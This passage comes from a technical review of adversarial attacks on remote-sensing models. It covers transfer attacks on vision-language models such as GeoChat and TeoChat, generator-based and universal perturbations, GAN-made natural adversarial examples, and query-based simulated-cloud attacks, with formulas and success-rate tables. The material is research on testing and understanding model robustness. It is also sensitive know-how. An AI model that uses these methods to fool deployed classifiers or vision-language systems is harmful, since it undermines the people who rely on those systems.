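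*GeoThreat* tests remote-sensing vision-language models most directly. It combines its five CLIP surrogates with momentum and random block shuffling, and aligns the attacked image's overall representation and most important patches with those of a target image. In the captioning test, it succeeded in 72.0% and 75.0% of cases against GeoChat on the two datasets, and in 70.8% and 72.6% against TeoChat. AttackVLM's ensemble succeeded in 30.2% to 54.6% of cases against the same models.

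The patch alignment accounts for little of that lead. Without it, *GeoThreat* still succeeded against TeoChat in 66.6% of cases on UC Merced images, compared with 70.8% for the full attack and 38.2% for AttackVLM. Shuffling and momentum, both known from attacks on ordinary classifiers, probably explain most of the lead over AttackVLM. Fu and colleagues credit shuffling for the good results of another competing attack.

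Fu and colleagues also tested scene classification by giving the models a list of AID's categories and asking which one applied. For each of ten fixed pairs of classes, they tried to make the models classify images of one class as the other. They report that *GeoThreat* had the highest success rate against every model and that GeoChat and TeoChat were more vulnerable than the general models, but they show these results only in a chart.

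GeoChat and TeoChat may be easier victims because their image encoders are public. *GeoChat* (2023) describes a model that uses the pretrained CLIP encoder ViT-L/14, and *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing* (2025) lists the same encoder for TeoChat. *GeoThreat*'s surrogates also include a ViT-L/14. If its weights matched the victims', the attack would be close to white-box for the image encoder. The single-surrogate results suggest a weaker connection. AttackVLM with ViT-L/14 alone succeeded against TeoChat in 8.6% and 13.8% of cases, while the larger ViT-H/14 reached 23.0% and 36.2%. The attacked images were also 224 pixels a side, smaller than the 336 that GeoChat's encoder takes.

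A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no transfer attack on geospatial foundation encoders, which learn directly from satellite data. The closest work, *DARN* (2025), tests one-step FGSM at a budget of 8/255 on TerraMind-L, a large frozen encoder of this kind. *DARN* describes no surrogate for this test and reports results from a single training run. It is therefore still unknown how well attacks transfer to scene classifiers built on these encoders.

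## Networks that generate perturbations

Most of the attacks described so far compute the perturbation for each image from scratch. A perturbation generator is a neural network that the attacker trains in advance to output a perturbation in a single forward pass. The attacker uses gradients to update the generator's weights instead of each image, and no longer needs the classifier that supplied those gradients once training ends.

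### Training the generator

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, set out the method for ordinary photographs. Their generator $G$ can take either of two inputs. If the input is an image, the output is a perturbation for that image. If the input is a fixed pattern of random noise, the output is one universal perturbation for all images. Training repeats four steps:

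1. Pass the image or the noise through the generator.
2. Scale the output to the budget, add it to a training image, and clip the pixel values to the permitted range.
3. Pass the altered image $x'$ through a classifier whose weights stay frozen, and compute a loss from its output.
4. Carry the gradient of that loss back through the classifier into the generator, and update only the generator's weights.

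The generator's loss has to fall as the classifier's error grows. For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues use $-\log J(x',y)$, where $J$ is the cross-entropy and $y$ is the true label. For targeted attacks, they use $\log J(x',\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the chosen label.

The logarithm in the untargeted loss makes training concentrate on the images that the perturbation does not yet fool. If the classifier gives the true class a probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's score is $(1-p)/(-\log p)$, which is about 1 at $p=0.99$ and about 0.2 at $p=0.01$. Plain cross-entropy instead gives more weight to images that are already fooled. Liu and colleagues' logit loss addresses this weakness in attacks on single images.

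*PAR-AdvGAN* (2025), a later generator attack on general images, applies the chain rule to the update. With $x'=x+G_\theta(x)$ and the scaling left out,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\Big(\frac{\partial G_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_{x'}\mathcal L(x').$$

The last factor is a gradient with respect to the image, the same kind that FGSM uses once to change the pixels of one image. Generator training instead uses it to update the weights $\theta$, where the effects of thousands of images accumulate. This training therefore requires a classifier that supplies the gradient.

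### Scaling to the budget

Nothing limits the size of a network's raw output. Poursaeed and colleagues therefore multiply it by

$$\min\Big(1,\frac{\epsilon}{\|G(\cdot)\|_p}\Big).$$

Suppose the perturbation can change each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255, and the largest absolute value in the network's output is 25. Scaling multiplies the output by $10/25=0.4$, so values of 25, −10 and 5 become 10, −4 and 2. An output whose largest absolute value is 6 stays the same, because the scaling factor never exceeds 1.

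Clipping each value separately would give 10, −10 and 5 instead, which preserves more of the change but distorts the pattern. With scaling, a single extreme value shrinks all the others, so training favours outputs that spread the change evenly. Poursaeed and colleagues observed this under the maximum-change limit, where their universal perturbation used the full permitted change at each pixel. Under a Euclidean limit, the perturbation included a bird-like shape in one corner.

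### Adding a discriminator

The scaling step limits the size of a perturbation but does not make the result look natural. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, tried to improve its appearance with a second network, the discriminator $D$, which outputs a number near 1 if an image looks original and near 0 if it looks altered. Training the two networks against each other makes the system a generative adversarial network (GAN), where "adversarial" refers to the contest between the networks. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* is not a GAN in this sense because its final version has no discriminator.

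The GAN part of the loss in Xiao and colleagues' method, AdvGAN, is

$$\mathcal L_{GAN}=\mathbb E_x\log D(x)+\mathbb E_x\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big).$$

The discriminator's updates raise this quantity and the generator's updates lower it. For example, if $D$ outputs 0.9 for an original and 0.2 for its altered version, the sum is −0.33. If the generator then produces a subtler perturbation and $D$'s output for the altered version rises to 0.6, the sum falls to −1.02.

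The combined loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{adv}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{GAN}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{hinge},\qquad \mathcal L_{hinge}=\mathbb E_x\max\big(0,\|G(x)\|_2-c\big).$$

Here $\mathcal L_{adv}$ rewards the classifier's error, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three terms. The hinge term is zero while a perturbation's Euclidean size stays below $c$ and grows in proportion to any excess. Unlike scaling, it is a soft limit, since the generator can exceed $c$ if doing so reduces the other loss terms enough. Xiao and colleagues separately capped the change in each pixel value when they compared attacks. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) uses the same loss definitions with a different generator.

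It is unclear whether the discriminator helps an attack cause errors. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Xiao and colleagues measured a success rate of 98.3% with the full loss and 91.1% without the GAN term, under the same limit on pixel changes. Poursaeed and colleagues report that adding a discriminator loss led to "sub-optimal results". Xiao and colleagues' AdvGAN made a separate perturbation for each digit, while Poursaeed and colleagues were testing universal patterns for photographs. A universal pattern is fixed, so it cannot follow the edges and textures of each image to look natural, as a perturbation made for one image can.

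### The cost of training

An iterative attack with $T$ steps computes $T$ gradients for each new image. A generator needs one long training run, then one forward pass per image, or no further network computation if its output is a universal perturbation. Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN perturbs 1,000 images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and over three hours for an optimisation-based attack. Poursaeed and colleagues measured 0.28 milliseconds per photograph for their generator, and, like the AdvGAN figure, this excludes training time.

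Whether training a generator saves computation depends on how many images the attacker wants to perturb. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images*, trained a generator on 1,900 overhead images for 50 iterations. If each iteration was one pass over those images, training took 95,000 gradients through the classifier. Five-step I-FGSM would use the same number on 19,000 images, so a generator saves little for an attacker who would otherwise use I-FGSM on a few thousand. Liu and colleagues' local mixing attack uses 750 gradients per image, so it would reach 95,000 after about 127 images.

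### Which classifier supplies the gradients

Xiao and colleagues call their basic setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs access to the victim's internals during training but not afterwards. Under the definitions used here, this is a white-box attack because the generator is trained using the victim's gradients. The attacker can then perturb a new image without querying the victim, but that alone does not make the method query-free.

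| Classifier used in training | Access to the victim |
|---|---|
| The victim itself | White-box during training |
| A copy trained on the victim's outputs | Black-box, query-based |
| A surrogate trained without the victim's outputs | Black-box, query-free |

In black-box mode, AdvGAN trains its generator against a second network that copies the victim. In static distillation, Xiao and colleagues collect the victim's outputs on images outside its training set and train the copy to reproduce them before training the generator. In dynamic distillation, they alternate between updating the generator and training the copy on the victim's outputs for the generator's newest adversarial examples. The table gives the success rates of these targeted attacks in per cent. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

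| Victim | Static copy | Dynamic copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7 | 93.4 |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6 | 90.1 |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3 | 81.8 |

Dynamic distillation greatly improves the attack because it corrects the copy on the images where the generator exploits the copy's mistakes. The generator's gradients still come from the copy, so the attack still has to transfer to the victim, but the repeated queries make this much easier. Xiao and colleagues, however, say that with this correction AdvGAN does not depend on transferability.

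An attacker who doesn't query the target can't use its responses to correct a perturbation, and transfer from an unrelated surrogate can be weak. Poursaeed and colleagues trained universal perturbations on ImageNet classifiers and measured the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes. A perturbation trained on VGG-16 had a fooling ratio of 93.9% on VGG-16, 89.6% on VGG-19 and 52.2% on ResNet152. A perturbation trained on ResNet152 had a ratio of 31.9% on VGG-16. Training on VGG-16 and VGG-19 together raised the ratio on ResNet152 only to 54.1%, presumably because the two VGG networks are so similar.

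### A universal perturbation for overhead scenes

Wang, Yin and colleagues brought this approach to scene classification in a paper they revised in 2023. Their generator is an encoder-decoder network, which compresses its input through several layers and then expands it to full size. It takes random noise from a normal distribution and outputs one universal perturbation. The attack has no discriminator, so it is not a GAN.

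The experiments used PatternNet, a dataset of 256 × 256 overhead images in 38 classes with 800 images each. The generator trained on 50 images per class, and the tests used another 9,158. The four classifiers were VGG16, VGG19, ResNet34 and ResNet101, with accuracies between 94.18% and 99.75% on unaltered images. Training limited the perturbations to a maximum change of 10.

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the true labels. The published formula minimises, over the generator's weights, the maximum loss over perturbations. This form is usually used in adversarial training to make a classifier more robust. Taken literally, the formula would train the generator to reduce the classifier's errors, but the surrounding text makes clear that the goal is to find a bounded perturbation that maximises the loss.

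After training, Wang, Yin and colleagues adjust the perturbation with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's output. They make one for each training image, reduce it to zeros and ones, and add all the maps together. The sum $s_{ij}$ is high at positions that matter for many images. Each perturbation value $v_{ij}$ then changes according to

$$v'_{ij}=\begin{cases}\alpha\,v_{ij}&\text{if }s_{ij}\ge T\\ \beta\,v_{ij}&\text{if }s_{ij}<T\end{cases}\qquad \alpha>1,\;0<\beta<1.$$

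This step strengthens the perturbation where the classifier is sensitive and weakens it elsewhere. The table gives the raw success rates afterwards, in per cent. Bold figures are same-model results, where the generator was trained on the victim, and the rest are cross-model results.

| Trained on | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet34 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | **95.75** | 92.78 | 85.93 | 86.76 |
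| VGG19 | 93.46 | **94.74** | 88.03 | 84.23 |
| ResNet34 | 76.10 | 72.30 | **96.26** | 86.31 |
| ResNet101 | 84.22 | 81.67 | 91.13 | **97.09** |

The highest rate, 97.09%, appears in the paper's abstract and is a white-box result. The same-model rates average 96.0%, and the cross-model rates average 85.2%. The cross-model average is 90.9% within a family and 82.4% between VGG and ResNet. As in the ImageNet experiments, perturbations trained on a VGG network transferred better to ResNets than those trained on a ResNet did to VGG networks.

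These cross-model rates are far above the 30.6% to 52.2% that Poursaeed and colleagues measured between single VGG and ResNet networks. Larger perturbations probably explain part of the difference. The VGG16 perturbation on PatternNet had a Euclidean norm of 3,375, or a root-mean-square average of about 7.6 per pixel value. Poursaeed and colleagues allowed a norm of up to 2,000, or about 5.2 per value if the photographs had the usual 224 pixels a side. The four PatternNet classifiers also share a dataset, which probably helps transfer.

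The saliency step changed the success rates very little. The rate rose from 95.72% to 95.75% on VGG16 and from 94.41% to 94.74% on VGG19, and cross-model rates moved by less than one percentage point in either direction. The step mainly reduced the perturbation's Euclidean size, by 16% on VGG16, 19% on VGG19 and 7% on ResNet101. The ResNet34 results are inconsistent. One table lists a success rate of 96.26% with a size of 3,846, and another lists 95.96% with a size of 3,513. The size before the step was 3,665, so the first pair would mean the perturbation grew.

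Even with a smaller Euclidean size, the final perturbations probably exceed the limit of 10 per value in the sensitive regions. A change of exactly 10 in every value would have a Euclidean size of 4,434, and the VGG16 perturbation measured 4,035 before the saliency step. Its values therefore averaged about 9.1, and many must have been close to the limit. Multiplying such values by more than one takes them past 10. Wang, Yin and colleagues state the limit only for training and mention no clipping afterwards.

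Two earlier ways of making universal perturbations served as baselines for the new method. The original iterative algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled the four classifiers in 66.35% to 89.29% of cases. A generator-based method by Zhang, Ruan and colleagues reached 93.31% to 96.27%, within 1.5 percentage points of the new method on every network. All of these perturbations were tested on the same model they were made for, so it remains open which method transfers best between scene classifiers.

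### Targeted universal examples

Bai, Wang and Wen (2022), in *Targeted Universal Adversarial Examples for Remote Sensing*, wanted a universal perturbation that also controls the wrong label. They do not use a generator. They start from random noise $\delta$ with the size of an image and update it directly to minimise the average cross-entropy for the target class $t$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb E_x\big[J(x+\delta,t)\big],\qquad \epsilon=15.$$

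A generator could produce a single universal perturbation $\delta$, but the attacker can also optimise its pixel values directly. In each of 500 iterations, the attacker adds $\delta$ to a batch of images, computes the gradient through the victim model, updates $\delta$ and brings it back within the budget.

They tested every class of EuroSAT as a target. EuroSAT contains 27,000 satellite images of 64 × 64 pixels in ten land-cover classes. Their success rate is the share of all test images that the victim assigns to class $t$, including images that already belong to $t$. The table gives the lowest rate over the ten targets, in per cent, beside those of three attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image.

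| Victim | Universal pattern | PGD | I-FGSM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.54 | 82.11 | 76.85 | 16.94 |
| DenseNet121 | 100.00 | 96.07 | 95.93 | 34.69 |
| RegNetX-400MF | 99.98 | 95.85 | 84.93 | 11.43 |
| ResNet18 | 99.69 | 98.85 | 96.65 | 20.48 |

The universal pattern appears to beat attacks designed for individual images because it was computed with 500 updates, while the iterative attacks had only five steps per image. Under the same perturbation budget, it cannot beat the best attack on an individual image, because that attack could use the same pattern.

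A pattern that turns every image into forest would soon look suspicious. Bai, Wang and Wen therefore propose a source-targeted version, which should move images from one source class $s$ to the target and leave the rest alone. Its loss adds a second term for images $x_o$ from the other classes:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{x_s}\big[J(x_s+\delta,t)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x_o}\big[J(x_o+\delta,f(x_o))\big],\qquad\alpha=1.$$

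The second term uses the victim's own prediction $f(x_o)$ as the label, because the victim makes some mistakes even without an attack. The next table gives the lowest and highest rates, in per cent, over ten pairs of classes and four victims on each dataset. The last column shows roughly how many of the "other" images belong to the target class, assuming classes of equal size.

| Dataset | Source images labelled as target | Other images labelled as target | Share truly in target class |
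|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 83.8–100 | 11.0–12.7 | 11 |
| AID | 67.2–100 | 2.6–4.7 | 3 |
| UC Merced | 42.0–100 | 6.1–16.3 | 5 |

On EuroSAT and AID, the pattern moves almost no unintended images to the target class. UC Merced is harder: such spillover reaches about 11 points, and for several pairs of classes roughly half the source images still get a label other than the target. The UC Merced rates are also less precise, because they vary in steps of two points, which implies only 50 source images per test.

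Bai, Wang and Wen test every attack on the same model they used to optimise it. They describe the setting as one without access to the victim "in evaluation", but the optimisation requires that access, and their conclusion states that they did not study transferability. Their success rates therefore do not measure what a query-free attacker could achieve. They also describe Xu and Ghamisi's universal examples as independent of the input image, although Xu and Ghamisi compute a separate perturbation for each image.

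*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trains a generator for targeted attacks on ordinary photographs and reports much better transfer to unknown classifiers than *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. Training against several versions of the same network improved transfer further. Perturbations also transferred better between ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which share skip connections, than from either to a VGG network.

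### Attack selectivity

Wang, Yin and colleagues found that universal perturbations also produce attack selectivity on PatternNet, using Chen and colleagues' term for the clustering of errors in a few classes. Although the attack was untargeted, VGG19 assigned more than 88% of the test images to three of the 38 classes. For ResNet101, the share in the classes it predicted most often exceeded 89%, which they consider equivalent to a targeted attack.

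A linear classifier shows why a universal perturbation has this effect. If the score of class $i$ is $w_i\cdot x$, adding the pattern $v$ gives

$$w_i\cdot(x+v)=w_i\cdot x+w_i\cdot v .$$

The second term is the same for every image. Suppose an airplane image has scores of 8 for airplane, 3 for storage tank and 1 for forest, and the pattern changes them by −2, +6 and +1. The new scores are 6, 9 and 2, so the classifier predicts storage tank. A forest image gets the same six-point rise for storage tank, so it often ends up in that class too. Neural networks are not linear, but Bai, Tian and colleagues produced a large shared shift by raising a single neuron, and it works in much the same way.

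The easiest way to fool a classifier on many images may therefore be to add faint evidence for one class. This fits Poursaeed and colleagues' interpretation of the bird-like shape in their untargeted perturbation. Their targeted patterns also resembled the target class.

Bai, Wang and Wen's results also bear on selectivity, although they do not discuss them in those terms. When they left out the second term of the source-targeted loss on EuroSAT, patterns trained on images from only one class also made the classifier assign between 60% and 100% of the other images to the target class. A pattern that adds evidence for a class evidently works on most images, whatever they show.

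The other sign comes from the results of one-step FGSM for each of the ten targets. Against DenseNet121, it succeeded in 99.93% of cases when the target was class 7 and in less than 0.5% for any other target. Against RegNetX-400MF, two targets had rates of 66.76% and 33.69%, and the other eight had zero. For each of the four networks, the ten rates add up to between 100% and 110%, as expected if FGSM pushed the images into the same one or two classes whatever the target. Class 7 is "residential" if the numbering follows the dataset's list, and a classifier might mistake strong pixel-level noise for the fine texture of a town.

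An attack can reach a nearly perfect untargeted success rate without letting the attacker choose the wrong label. A pattern that moves every PatternNet image to one class fools the classifier on 37 of the 38 classes, or 97.4% of images if the classes are equally large. ResNet101's 97.09% is just below that level. For transferred perturbations, Wang, Yin and colleagues' tables give only error rates, so they do not show whether a victim's errors fall into the same classes as the surrogate's, which an attacker would need to know to cause a particular mistake.

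### Evidence on GAN attacks

Neither of the two remote-sensing methods above is a GAN. A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that measured the transfer of a GAN attack on optical scene classifiers, although journal articles without a preprint may contain one. This gap is consistent with Ma and colleagues' 2024 observation that most attack methods in remote sensing were still white-box. Other GANs output whole images instead of perturbations or are used for defence, so they do not fill the gap.

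*ULAN* (2023) presents a "universal local adversarial network" for target recognition in synthetic aperture radar images, which are formed from microwave echoes. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a classifier's output back to the pixels that contributed to it. Wang, Yin and colleagues use saliency maps for a similar purpose. An earlier radar study that they cite found that universal perturbations mislead radar classifiers. But radar images have different noise and texture from optical ones, and recognising a vehicle is a different task from labelling a scene, so this work supports the mechanism but not any particular success rate for scene classifiers.

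*Research on generative adversarial attacks under black-box conditions* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest comparison for measured transfer with a GAN, but it uses small general images. It leaves the classifier out of the generator's loss. The generator takes an image, its true label and a target label, and outputs an altered image. The discriminator takes an image and a label, and is trained to give high scores to real images with their correct labels and low scores to generated images with the target label. The generator's loss rewards a high discriminator score for the altered image under the target label and penalises its squared difference from the original.

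The discriminator partly replaces a surrogate classifier, which this loss does not include. The discriminator trains on labelled images and has to learn which features belong to which class, so its gradients can be used to train the generator to make an image resemble the target class. The attacker still needs labelled data with the victim's classes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the generator against seven classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs. They compared it with six gradient attacks at the same Euclidean perturbation size. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent for the GAN and for GRA, one of the gradient attacks that transferred best. Each GRA figure is the best result from any surrogate other than the victim.

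| Victim | CIFAR-10, GAN | CIFAR-10, GRA | SVHN, GAN | SVHN, GRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 47.9 | 40.1 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| VGG-19 | 48.7 | 43.7 | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 56.0 | 31.4 | 73.4 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 49.0 | 12.9 | 72.2 | 77.2 |
| SENet | 37.6 | 11.8 | 65.0 | 40.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.3 | 15.5 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| DenseNet-201 | 43.9 | 14.5 | 62.9 | 41.6 |

The GAN's advantage is largest where no surrogate closely resembles the victim. On SVHN, GRA does better against each ResNet when the other ResNet is the surrogate, but an attacker who knows nothing about the victim could not count on choosing that surrogate. The GAN doesn't require this choice. Its average success rate was 47% on CIFAR-10 and 69% on SVHN, while GRA's same-model rates were 84% to 98% on CIFAR-10 and 91% to nearly 100% on SVHN. The GAN is therefore much less effective than the white-box attack, but its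 results are more even across victims.

Zhang and colleagues set the Euclidean size of these changes to 15 but do not specify the pixel scale, so it is unclear how visible the changes are. A size of 15 averages 0.27 over the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image. If they measured it on pixel values between 0 and 1, the average change is about 69 out of 255, far more than the scene-classification attacks allow. If they measured it on CIFAR-10 images after their standardisation, the average change is about 14, close to the budgets of 10 and 15 used for overhead images.

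## Generated images, clouds and fog

Nearly all the attacks described so far keep every pixel value close to the original. An attacker can instead drop that limit and require the image to look like something a satellite could have recorded. *Generating corner cases for crashtesting deep networks* argues that added perturbations are unrealistic in applications such as remote sensing, and proposes generating the entire input so that it is both realistic and hard to classify. Researchers call such images natural or unrestricted adversarial examples. In remote sensing, researchers have made them by training a GAN to generate new data and by adding simulated clouds or fog to existing images.

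### Small changes and natural-looking changes

A pixel budget permits every image within $\epsilon$ of the original, however unnatural it looks. A natural-looking attack may use any image that looks real and still shows the original class, a set that no formula defines. Neither set contains the other. Suppose a cloud with a pixel value of 220 covers a roof with a value of 60 at 65% opacity. The new value is $0.35\times60+0.65\times220=164$, a change of 104. This is more than six times a budget of 16, yet the cloud may look natural. Coloured noise of size 16 stays within the budget but may not look like anything a camera would record.

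The attacker searches a permitted set of perturbations for one that causes an error, so a higher success rate may only mean that the set is larger. If a cloud attack succeeds on 90% of images and a noise attack on 99%, these rates don't show which attack is stronger. Measuring both perturbations in the same norm doesn't settle the question either. Ma and colleagues make this point about their simulated clouds, which are larger than competing perturbations in both the maximum and Euclidean norms but, in their view, look more natural.

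Dropping the budget also removes a safeguard. A change of 8/255 can hardly hide an airplane, but a cloud can. If people can no longer recognise the airplane, the image is not an adversarial example, even if the classifier gets it wrong. Experimenters therefore have to ask people both whether the image looks real and which label they would give it. Ordinary clouds also cause errors, so experiments need a control with random clouds of the same thickness. Only errors beyond those in the control can be attributed to the optimisation.

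### Reweighting the data that a GAN imitates

An ordinary GAN learns to imitate its training data. Burnel, Fatras and Courty (2020), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Hyperspectral examples with a modified Wasserstein GAN*, changed which data it imitates. Their method gives more weight to real samples that the victim mislabels, so the generator learns to produce more samples of that kind. It has four steps:

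1. Submit each labelled sample $x_i$ to the victim and record $c_i$, the probability it gives to the true class.
2. Convert the probabilities into weights $p_i$ that sum to one, with larger weights where $c_i$ is low.
3. Train the GAN on the weighted data.
4. Draw new samples from the generator and submit them to the victim.

The GAN is a Wasserstein GAN. In place of a discriminator that outputs a probability, it has a critic $D$ that gives each sample a score on an open-ended scale. With the weights included, the training objective is

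$$\min_G\max_D\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\,D(x_i)-\mathbb E_z\,D(G(z)),$$

where the generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into a sample. The critic's score may not change faster than the sample itself does. Under that limit, the maximum over $D$ equals the Wasserstein distance between the weighted data and the generated data, which is the least average distance one would have to move the samples of one set to turn it into the other. Burnel and colleagues enforce the limit with a penalty on steep gradients. (Their printed formula adds this penalty to the quantity that the critic maximises, which would reward steepness. It should be subtracted.)

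Setting every $p_i$ to $1/N$ gives an ordinary Wasserstein GAN. The opposite extreme, hard weighting, keeps only the samples the victim gets wrong, but an accurate victim leaves too few of them to train a GAN. Burnel and colleagues therefore use a softmax. Written in terms of the error $1-c_i$, it is

$$p_i=\frac{\exp\big(w(1-c_i)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(w(1-c_j)\big)} .$$

The coefficient $w$, which they call a temperature, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the errors. The table shows its effect on a dataset of three samples, in percentages of the total weight.

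| Victim's probability for the true class | Uniform | $w=5$ | $w=20$ | Hard weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33.3 | 3.9 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 33.3 | 78.6 | 99.75 | 100 |

Burnel and colleagues used $w=20$, which comes close to hard weighting in this example. The difference matters more if the victim makes no errors on the attacker's data, because hard weighting then leaves nothing to train on, while the softmax shifts the weight to the samples the victim classified with the least confidence.

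The method is black-box because it never uses the victim's gradients, but it does query the victim once per labelled sample before training starts, because it computes the weights from the victim's scores. The generator's gradients come only from the critic, not from a copy of the victim as in AdvGAN's black-box mode, and no term in the loss directly rewards an error.

The generator also produces new samples rather than disguising a given one, so an attacker can't use it to get a particular harbour image misclassified without a further step. Burnel and colleagues describe two earlier methods that search a GAN's input numbers instead. Zhao and colleagues convert a real image into such numbers and alter them slightly until the victim misclassifies the result. Song and colleagues look for inputs that lower the victim's confidence while a second classifier still assigns the intended class.

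### The test on single spectra

The 2020 experiment was a proof of concept on hyperspectral data from the University of Houston campus and its surroundings. Each sample was a single pixel, with 48 brightness values for bands between 380 and 1,050 nanometres. The victim was a small convolutional network that classifies the material in the pixel, and its overall accuracy was only 52%. The next table compares Burnel and colleagues' success rates, averaged over ten runs, with the errors the victim already made on real spectra.

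| Class | Victim's accuracy on real spectra | Errors on real spectra | Success of generated spectra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy grass | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Car | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Crosswalk | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The 0.99 for crosswalks is weak evidence that reweighting helps, because a GAN that copied the crosswalk data perfectly, without any reweighting, would produce spectra that the victim mislabels 95% of the time. The result for healthy grass is stronger evidence, because the generated spectra caused errors more than three times as often as real ones.

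Burnel and colleagues observe that a more accurate classifier yields fewer adversarial examples because it leaves the generator fewer errors to learn from. This is a serious obstacle to attacking scene classifiers. A classifier with 95% accuracy mislabels about five of the 100 images in a UC Merced class, and the generator would have to learn from those five how to produce 196,608 pixel values instead of 48.

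It is also uncertain how many generated spectra are really grass. In a plot by Burnel and colleagues, the mean and standard deviation of these spectra followed healthy grass more closely than evergreen trees or stressed grass, the two classes the victim predicted most often. These statistics don't show that each spectrum belongs to the healthy grass class. Some real pixels may have fooled the victim because they were mislabelled or contained part of a tree, and the reweighting favours those pixels.

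Song and colleagues' method did worse in a visual comparison. It produced a noisy spectrum for healthy grass and an unrealistic one for crosswalks, and it found no adversarial example for cars in 100 runs of 10,000 iterations.

In the journal version, *Generating natural adversarial Remote Sensing Images* (2022), Burnel, Fatras and colleagues went beyond single pixels. They generated hyperspectral images and also modified existing images to fool an object detector. Starting from an existing image brings the method closer to what an attacker would need. They also included a perceptual evaluation with human annotators, the kind of check that the 2020 study left for later. But a detector's errors do not give a success rate for scene classifiers.

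### Building a cloud from a few numbers

In a simulated weather attack, the attacker adds weather over an existing image and controls only that addition. Earlier attacks of this kind targeted detection models. *Defense Against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on models that find the most prominent objects in a scene. It jointly adjusts an image's exposure and an additive perturbation while keeping the result close to a cloudy image. Ma and colleagues object that this attack needs the victim's gradients, leaves visible noise and covers the whole image with cloud. They also criticise Tang and colleagues' attack on aerial object detectors because it imitated the colours of snow, fog, shadows and sun flares but drew them as unnatural rings and triangles.

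Ma and colleagues (2024) generate their own clouds with Perlin noise, which Ken Perlin introduced in 1985 to create natural-looking textures in computer graphics. The method lays a grid over the image and assigns a two-dimensional vector $\vec g$ to each corner. For a point inside a cell, it computes $\vec g\cdot\vec d$ for each of the four corners, where $\vec d$ is the displacement from the corner to the point. It then blends the four results smoothly, giving nearer corners more weight.

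At the centre of a cell, all four corners count equally. Suppose the arrows are (1, 0) at the lower left, (0, 1) at the lower right, (0, 1) at the upper left and (−1, 0) at the upper right. The dot products are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the noise value is their average, 0.25. Reversing the upper-left arrow changes its dot product from −0.5 to 0.5 and doubles the noise value to 0.5. If the noise determines cloud opacity, the cloud becomes thicker there, so an attacker can control the cloud by choosing the arrows.

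A coarse grid produces broad banks of cloud and a fine one produces wisps. Ma and colleagues add up five grids, from 4 × 4 to 64 × 64 cells. Together these have 5,709 corners, each with an arrow set by two numbers. That makes 11,418 numbers to choose, too many for a search that can only query the victim. They therefore train a GAN to turn 52 numbers into all the arrows. Its discriminator compares the output with ordinary random Perlin grids, 5,000 for each grid size. Unlike the perturbation generators in the previous section, the GAN has no classifier in its loss, so it doesn't learn how to cause errors and only makes the search smaller. The 52 numbers can produce only a small fraction of the clouds that freely chosen arrows could form.

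The attacker searches over 58 numbers in total. Fifty-two determine the arrows, five set the mixture of coarse and fine grids, and one sets the greatest opacity, between 0.1 and 0.65. If $M$ is the resulting opacity at each pixel and $c$ is the colour of the cloud, the finished image is

$$x_{adv}=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot c .$$

The colour $c$ is a mix of the cloud mask and the average colour of the original image. Ma and colleagues also shift the cloud slightly between colour channels and vary its strength across them, following recommendations from earlier work on synthetic clouds.

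### Searching for a cloud by querying the victim

Differential evolution starts with 100 random settings of the 58 numbers. In each round, it does the following for every setting:

1. Build a new setting by taking one randomly chosen member of the population and adding half the difference between two others.
2. Take each number from this new setting with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise keep the old number.
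3. Draw the cloud, submit the image to the victim and compute the sum of the probability of the true class and 0.25 times the mean squared change to the image.
4. Keep whichever setting has the lower sum.

The term for the squared change discourages thick clouds. The search ends when the victim makes an error or after 3,000 queries.

Ma and colleagues tested eight classifiers and compared the cloud attack with two other query-based attacks. SimBA-DCT is a version of the random-direction method by Guo and colleagues. Square Attack tries coloured blocks at random positions, with a maximum change of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 out of 255. The success rates are percentages averaged over the eight classifiers, and the query counts include only successful attacks.

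| Attack | UC Merced, success | UC Merced, queries | NWPU-RESISC45, success | NWPU-RESISC45, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | 90.72 | 207 | 94.73 | 149 |
| SimBA-DCT | 89.83 | 581 | 93.69 | 434 |
| Square Attack | 98.74 | 229 | 99.81 | 98 |

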